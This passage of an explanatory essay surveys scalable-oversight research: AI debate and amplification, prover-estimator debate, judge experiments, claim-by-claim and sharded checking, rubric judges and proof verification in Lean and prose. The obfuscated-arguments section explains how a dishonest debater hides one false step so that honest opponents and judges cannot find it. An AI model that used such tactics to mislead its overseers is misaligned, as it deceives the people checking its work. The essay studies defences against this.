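that is, if there is a statement x that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because every problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula of this kind, which is a textbook result.

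One such problem is which player can win from a given position in Go when the number of moves is limited. Two strong players can debate the question by playing the game, and an amateur only has to check that they follow the rules and count the score.

Idealized amplification can also solve every problem in PSPACE. If the formula contains 100 yes-or-no choices, a worker can try the first choice both ways and give each case to another worker, who does the same with the next choice. The tree is 100 levels deep but has 2^100 leaves, about 10^30. A debate makes each choice once, so it follows a single path through the tree.

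The exact ranking depends on how one defines the procedures. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* first placed both debate and amplification in PSPACE. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, argues that amplification reaches all problems solvable in exponential time, and that debate with cross-examination reaches a class at least as large. These are lower bounds, so a better proof could raise any of them.

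The theoretical ranking of the two approaches matters little when choosing between producing answers and checking them, because no real system has unlimited debaters or 10^30 workers. Both can in principle go far beyond what the judge could do alone, but they differ in the resources they need in practice. Debate seems to need very little human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many places in a transcript the judge has to inspect, and finds that for every problem in PSPACE this number needs to grow only logarithmically with the question's length. But the debaters have to be good enough to lead the judge to the right place.

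### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano discovered how serious this requirement is when they had people debate physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The honest debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't show where the argument failed. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

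Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, and exactly one of them is false. Bob is certain that the conclusion is wrong but has no idea which step is false. If he picks one at random, the judge will find it true 99 times out of 100, and Alice will win. If Bob is honest, he can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being false.

In another debate, Alice defends a true conclusion with 100 true steps, and a dishonest Bob says the same thing. The judge has a hard time telling the two debates apart. A judge who starts from even odds and finds no error in k random steps should put the probability that the argument is sound at 100/(200 − k). This is 53% after ten steps and 67% after fifty. To reach 95%, the judge has to check 95 of the 100 steps.

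Random checking would work better if the argument could survive a few errors. Suppose the conclusion is false only if at least 20 of the 100 steps are false. If it is false, thirteen random checks would find a false step more than 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted with arguments that are small enough to search or that only many errors could overturn. They believe that many important decisions have neither kind of argument.

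#### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime picks a number X, then says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality.

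There is also a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and that A implies F. If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion to attack. A slightly more elaborate version of this split keeps exactly one statement false however often the debater repeats it, so after ten rounds 1,023 of the 1,024 statements are true.

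People can do this informally. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater would look for a subclaim that an honest expert might plausibly use and that had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. Repeating this gives the debater either a true claim to defend or plenty of false assumptions to draw on. The honest arguments did not look much better. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had 20 to 30 statements before they were half finished, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement at the bottom of the argument to side with the honest debater.

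One commenter proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind, and Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But an expert may recognize such an argument only because, after working through many physics problems, they feel that the approach will get messy. A judge without that experience cannot check the feeling.

#### What is left of PSPACE

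The theoretical result is much weaker when the debaters have limited computing power. According to Barnes and Christiano, a judge can then trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full, which the judge can check using random choices. But if the debaters can write out the whole proof, there is little need for a debate, because many judges could check every step and apply the weakest-link rule, as Ought did with its claim trees.

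Barnes thinks amplification has the same problem. A tree of workers may contain subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer, and people can't always distinguish such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. Obfuscated arguments are therefore a reason to doubt any procedure that accepts a large tree after examining only a small part of it, whether the tree produces an answer or checks one.

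### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the root claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her.
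2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The game draws a true-or-false value for each subclaim from these probabilities and works out what the values imply about the claim above. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
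4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the game continues from there.
5. At the bottom, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

The scoring between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who lost points early can more than recover them when Bob's estimates are finally checked against a human judgment.

Now let Alice use the argument with 100 steps and one hidden flaw. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is false, and that he has no idea which, so he gives every step a 99% chance of being true. His estimates fit together, and Alice gains nothing from the first comparison. She then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.01. If it is the false one, she loses 0.99. Because she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her average gain is

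0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), such an argument would at least let her force a draw in an ordinary debate. In this game the argument doesn't help her, and Bob won by admitting exactly how uncertain he was.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in the general case, for any fixed strategy of Alice's, Bob can use limited extra effort to compute estimates that she can't reliably distinguish from the truth. The proof starts with uniform estimates and corrects them whenever Alice could exploit an error, which can happen only a limited number of times. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that training produces one.

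#### The price for honest arguments

Suppose instead that all 100 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still estimate 99% for every step and claim that one of them is wrong. An honest Alice then gains 0.01 for certain, while a dishonest Alice gains zero on average. With several levels of splitting, the difference shrinks further and soon becomes too small to learn from.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in every step can add up to certainty that the conclusion is wrong. Now suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. At least ten of the 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is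 about 4.

The honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up, and the number of subclaims per split has to stay small. The proven limit on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on some of them. It also depends on the human judgments at the bottom being correct.

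If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, the game rejects it even when it is right. This doesn't help a dishonest Alice, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one false lemma can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to software that checks formal proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, so this account follows the corrected version of July 2026.

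#### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim to pursue or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

One example is a claim that depends on what a majority of 99 papers found. If Alice says that exactly 50 support it, Bob can object that one bad paper would change the result. If she says that 66 do and there is in fact no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob will catch a false statement about a quarter of the time by picking one of the 66 at random. With three levels of such splits, he reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 64 attempts, although the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

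These rules protect the honest side on every question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only ask for human judgments, with no information about how people reach them, needs on the order of ρ^d queries for a tree with d levels. So a new set of rules won't make long, fragile arguments checkable with few queries. That would require knowing more about the judgments or finding a less fragile argument for the same conclusion.

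### Debates with human and model judges

The theory assumes that people judge reliably once a question is small enough. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports how 507 people judged real debates between AI models. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a little-known development, such as mirror life, and another defended a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

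In the main condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single model argued for one answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement in the main condition is statistically significant, but it is a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, and a group that guessed would get 53 or more right about one time in twelve. The result is decent evidence that debate moves people away from mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that they end up reliable. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

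Most model judges gained little. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the stronger models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so a debate was less likely to help them and more likely to mislead them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a model judge benefits from debate. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a second copy (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the model that wrote the solution, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at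 telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the first critique, and the judges did just as well. For tasks like these, nearly all of the benefit came from one level of criticism. The argument for following a branch further applies to problems too large for a judge to settle after a single objection, and neither experiment included any. The judges in both experiments could read the entire exchange, and those in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could also read the full problem and solution.

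## Language models that check in small pieces

Ought needed 1,552 human judgments to check 49 arguments in the deeper trees of its 2020 experiment. Language models can make that many small judgments cheaply, so researchers can use thousands of cases to compare divided checking with a judge who sees everything at once. Researchers have split texts into claims, long checklists into short ones, overall quality into separate criteria, and proofs into steps. Splitting sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, depending mostly on who chose the pieces and how much of the material each judge can still see.

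### Checking a text claim by claim

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) looks for statements in a summary that the original document doesn't support. George and Stuhlmüller worked at Elicit, the company that grew out of Ought. One call to a model lists the claims in the summary. Each claim then goes to a separate call, which also receives the document and returns the probability that the document supports the claim. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole summary, and a low score marks it as faulty.

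With ChatGPT as the checker, the method judged 71.2% of 4,000 test items correctly. When a single prompt told ChatGPT to write out and verify every claim, accuracy was 63.3%, nearly eight points lower than with separate calls. The stronger GPT-4 hardly benefited from separate calls, scoring 76.2% with them and 75.5% when it reasoned step by step about the whole summary.

George and Stuhlmüller also read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed every time GPT-4 had found a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it had found one unsupported. As in Ought's claim trees, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims checked, so a long summary may fail even if every claim in it is accurate.

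A summary is easier to split than a single complicated claim, because nearly every sentence in a summary is already a claim that someone can check. The obvious way to split "After leaving the band, she wrote her only novel" is to ask whether she left the band and whether she wrote a novel. The answer to both questions may be yes even if she wrote the novel before leaving, or wrote three novels, because neither question includes "after" or "only".

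*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains models to split claims better. The model receives a claim and a document, writes a question about part of the claim, and answers it from the document. It repeats this until it gives a verdict, "supported" or "refuted". The paper compares models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with eight earlier splitting methods, most of which only prompt a model to divide the claim. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on refuted claims, so guessing scores 50%. "Familiar" benchmarks share sources with the training data.

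| Method | 3B, familiar | 3B, new | 7B, familiar | 7B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly for a verdict | 79.2% | 62.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Best earlier splitting method | 75.1% | 59.8% | 81.9% | 67.0% |
| Trained splitting | 83.9% | 63.2% | 86.3% | 69.8% |

The smaller model did worse when it split claims without being trained to. Even the best earlier method lost 4.1 points on familiar benchmarks and 2.9 on new ones. With the larger model, all eight methods did worse than a direct question on familiar benchmarks, although four did better on new ones. Each extra question gives the model another chance to leave something out or answer wrongly, and the verdict depends on those answers. Models also have trouble finding a good division when they split up the work of producing an answer.

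Training rewarded questions that mattered to the verdict. A second model predicted the verdict from all of the answers, then predicted it again without one of them. A question scores 1 if the prediction is right only when its answer is included, ½ if it is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and −1 if it is right only without that answer. The lowest-scoring question determines the score for the whole set. The researchers had first had the second model rate each question's relevance, but it gave nearly all of them about 0.9, including ones barely related to the claim. Training without the reward lowered performance by only 0.1 points on familiar benchmarks but by 4.8 on new ones.

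These results are good evidence that a model has to learn to split claims, but weaker evidence that a model with this skill does better than one that judges whole claims. The trained models had also learned from the correct verdicts on thousands of claims, and Roy Dipta and colleagues don't report results for a model that received the same training but answered directly. On two new benchmarks, the 3B model's advantage over a direct question was only half a point. One of these benchmarks was probably not entirely new, because it shares its name and source with 1,069 of the 5,464 training claims.

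### Giving each judge fewer verdicts

A judge can also have too many questions to answer at once. In PaperBench, for example, experts grade each attempt to replicate AI research against a hundred or more criteria. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) found that a model's verdicts become less reliable as the list of criteria it receives in one call gets longer. Their remedy, sharding, splits the list into groups and checks each group in a separate call that still includes the complete submission.

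Several calls might do better than one simply because they do more work, so the comparison has to rule this out. Suppose there are 120 criteria, and twelve calls judge ten each with a budget of B per call. A single judge with budget B has a twelfth as much for each criterion. Akinwande and colleagues therefore also tested a single judge with the panel's whole budget, 12B in this example. This judge has as much budget per criterion as the panel, but has to return 120 verdicts in one call instead of ten. The panel still does some extra work, since every call has to process the submission again.

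They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The judges were Claude models from Anthropic.

| Material | Judge | One call | One call, full budget | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
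| Research replication, 116 criteria | Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal work | Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions | Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

If chance agreement is 50%, the improvement in the first row means the judge agrees with the experts on 89% of the criteria instead of 80%. But that row comes from one submission, and across four submissions sharding beat the full-budget judge by an average of 0.098, about half the improvement in that row. The legal result covers thirteen tasks, and its advantage over the full-budget judge is barely distinguishable from zero.

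A single judge can do better with more structure. The researchers had a judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each criterion. Sharding beat this judge by only 0.019 with 16 criteria, but by 0.173 with 116, where the table also did worse than simply asking for all the verdicts. When the researchers required an overloaded judge to report which decisions it had checked, it reported leaving 73% to 84% unchecked.

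Akinwande and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. The chance that a call catches a real failure is

ρ · g(b/n) · h(n),

where ρ is the chance that the evidence reveals the failure at all, b is the call's budget and n is its number of verdicts. The factor g rises with the budget per verdict. The factor h stays near 1 until n exceeds what the judge can handle, and then falls. A larger budget raises only g, while sharding also raises h.

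This also explains why sharding often makes no difference. The 22 clinical questions overloaded Haiku 4.5 but not the stronger Opus 4.8, which agreed with the experts about equally well however the questions were grouped. Dividing the work also didn't help on bundles of up to 64 code patches or on lists of easy factual checks. Dividing it too finely can make the results worse. In one comparison, judging criteria in groups of 32 gave a kappa of 0.86, while judging one per call gave 0.73 and used about 23 times as many input tokens.

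The researchers also tried splitting criteria into smaller checks. This helped on one dataset where the criteria divided naturally into parts, but on average it had no benefit or made results worse. As with claims, having a model write smaller questions is much riskier than distributing questions written by an expert.

Sharding is almost the reverse of Ought's design. Ought's judges saw at most a few hundred characters of a review, whereas sharding shows each judge all the material but gives it fewer questions to decide. The results are strong evidence for giving a busy judge fewer questions, but they don't show that a judge can do without most of the material, so they are less useful for a submission too large for any judge to read.

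### Scoring an answer by separate criteria

Lawyers and scientists wrote the checklists in those experiments. For a short story or a piece of health advice, somebody first has to decide what makes an answer good and write that into a rubric. Judging each criterion separately could then prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason for separate judgments.

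*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares several ways of using the same six criteria to judge reports. The judge accepted 95.8% of correct reports when the criteria formed a yes-or-no checklist, and 97.9% when they were written as one paragraph and it gave an overall judgment. It caught every flawed report both ways, so with only six criteria, considering them separately made hardly any difference.

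Having the criteria at all made a large difference. Without them, the judges accepted every correct report but also 75% to 100% of the reports that missed a finding, because they had no instruction to check for completeness.

A longer checklist isn't necessarily better. The paper also tested a model-generated checklist, and a report had to pass every check, as under the weakest-link rule. The judge accepted only 20.8% of correct reports with the first four checks and 4.2% with all twelve. Multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall rate to within two percentage points.

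How well models judge individual criteria depends heavily on the subject. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model judges agreed with human experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria the experts considered violated, but on only 22% to 49% of those they considered satisfied. Such strictness would do less harm if a judge only had to rank answers and was equally strict with each one.

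Clearer criteria may not fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model split rubrics into smaller criteria and clarify them. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. The procedure also allowed ordinary code to check any criterion that didn't require judgment, but the model found none among the 75 criteria.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used criteria one at a time to train a 4-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the model writes several responses. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on a single criterion, and a response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The researchers add another criterion on a fixed schedule, which is every 100 training steps for stories. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. They compared this method with a judge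 that reads the whole rubric from the start and gives each response one score.

| Judging during training | Stories: win rate against the original model | Health advice: improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, one score | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric, pairs | 69.6% | — |
| Criteria added one at a time, scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added one at a time, pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

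For stories, comparing pairs accounts for most of the gain. Adding criteria one at a time improved results by about four points with pairs and made no difference with scores. For health advice, adding criteria one at a time accounts for most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects without judging the whole answer, while the quality of a plot depends on nearly everything in the story.

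The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of judging the criteria separately, because it also introduced them gradually, which makes the score harder to exploit in training. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, but they didn't compare the trained model's stories with those from a model trained on the whole rubric.

Models trained on just one criterion for 200 steps kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Even an accurate judgment of one criterion can therefore be a bad guide to a story's overall quality.

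### Proofs that a program can check

Divided checking works best on proofs written for a computer, even though a single wrong step can invalidate them. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a program can verify. The program checks each inference by fixed rules, using only the relevant definitions and the statements of the results the inference relies on.

Even a 1% error rate per step makes a long chain of judgments by people or language models useless. The proof-checking program Lean has such a low error rate that a proof can have millions of steps, although its core checker has had at least one bug. A dishonest debater gains nothing by hiding one false step among a hundred true ones, because Lean checks every step.

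On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and cubes. The conjecture held that the number of edges needed to get from any corner of a polytope to any other is at most some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides. Mathematicians had tried to settle the question in an open online collaboration in 2010, as Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The disproof constructs polytopes with two corners so far apart that no polynomial limit can hold.

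In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepts the result without having looked at the proof, because it comes with a Lean certificate. Huiberts could not have examined an example either, since by an AI model's account the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts had a good reason to accept a long argument without reading it, which is very close to what Ought hoped to achieve.

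#### What Lean leaves to people

Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A version about "natural numbers" looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

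An expert would notice this mistake quickly, but other statements are much longer. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The statement of one Lean version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the successful proof is by far the best evidence that they are right. This view is reasonable because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

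Readers also have to check that the Lean code covers the result they care about. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of them came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's main result proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but the phrase "checked in Lean" could easily mislead someone who doesn't open the file.

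People can divide this remaining work by checking one definition each. But whoever checks a definition must know what mathematicians mean by the term, and Lean has no rule for testing whether the definition matches that meaning.

### Proofs in ordinary prose

Most arguments are not written in Lean. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) say that formal proofs are easier to check because every statement has exactly one meaning and every part lists its assumptions and conclusions. A sentence of prose can have several meanings and often relies on things the writer expects the reader to know or work out.

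Writers can leave out a great deal. According to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), Grigori Perelman proved the conjecture in three preprints totaling fewer than 70 pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian then wrote a book of more than 500 pages to fill in the details, and the Lean version mainly follows the book. Someone checking the preprints one sentence at a time would often have found no complete inference to check. Filling in the details can also reveal mistakes. Tan's *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) reports many errors and omissions in a published argument, all of which the Lean version corrects.

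A model can translate prose into Lean, but the translation may be wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that does this for people writing proofs. Of the 56 proofs that experts judged entirely correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so more than a quarter failed the check.

#### Step by step or all at once

Language models can instead judge the prose itself. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a model divide each proof into steps and then judge one highlighted step at a time. They accepted a proof only if every step passed. Accepted proofs were more likely to be correct than those accepted when the whole proof was judged at once, but so many correct proofs were rejected that overall accuracy was significantly lower. Mahdavi and colleagues think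 the likely reason is the strict rule that every step must pass.

Judging whole proofs isn't reliable either. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed solutions to two hard competition problems, and a majority vote over five judgments didn't help. High scores on a test can also be misleading. On one collection of proofs, a crude rule based on the word "triangle" and lines of dashes was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote better proofs tended to separate sections with dashes.

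Barkallah and colleagues had more success with divided checking because they first had a model rewrite the proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument linking them. A separate model call checks each module, assuming the results it relies on are correct. Another call then reviews all the objections and picks out the serious ones. The researchers repeat the procedure several times and combine the errors found.

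One of their examples is a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d, then later uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. This mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the module puts the earlier result right next to the argument that misuses it.

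Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a judge of the whole proof on three sets of proofs:

- On 200 AI-written competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the divided method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps.
- On 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, the divided method found more of the errors and raised fewer other objections. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.
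- On 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, which contained 24 errors according to expert referees, a single run of the divided method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54%. About three quarters of the objections were correct with either method.

The last difference is about three errors, which would be weak evidence alone, but all three comparisons point the same way. On the competition proofs, the researchers also had a model check the rewritten proof in one call, and this worked better than judging the original. So some of the improvement comes from stating premises and conclusions clearly, even without dividing the checking. Judging the original steps in isolation did worse than the full method. This probably helps explain why Mahdavi and colleagues got a worse result from dividing proofs, since they divided the prose without first making each piece complete.

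*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) divides the work differently. It trains one model both to write proofs and to find flaws in them. Like the checkers of summaries, a model that looks for flaws sometimes reports ones that aren't there, so a second check, called meta-verification, examines the objections. According to the paper, this substantially reduced the number of invented flaws. The second check can start from a specific objection, much as a person can often confirm a reported bug that they would not have found alone.
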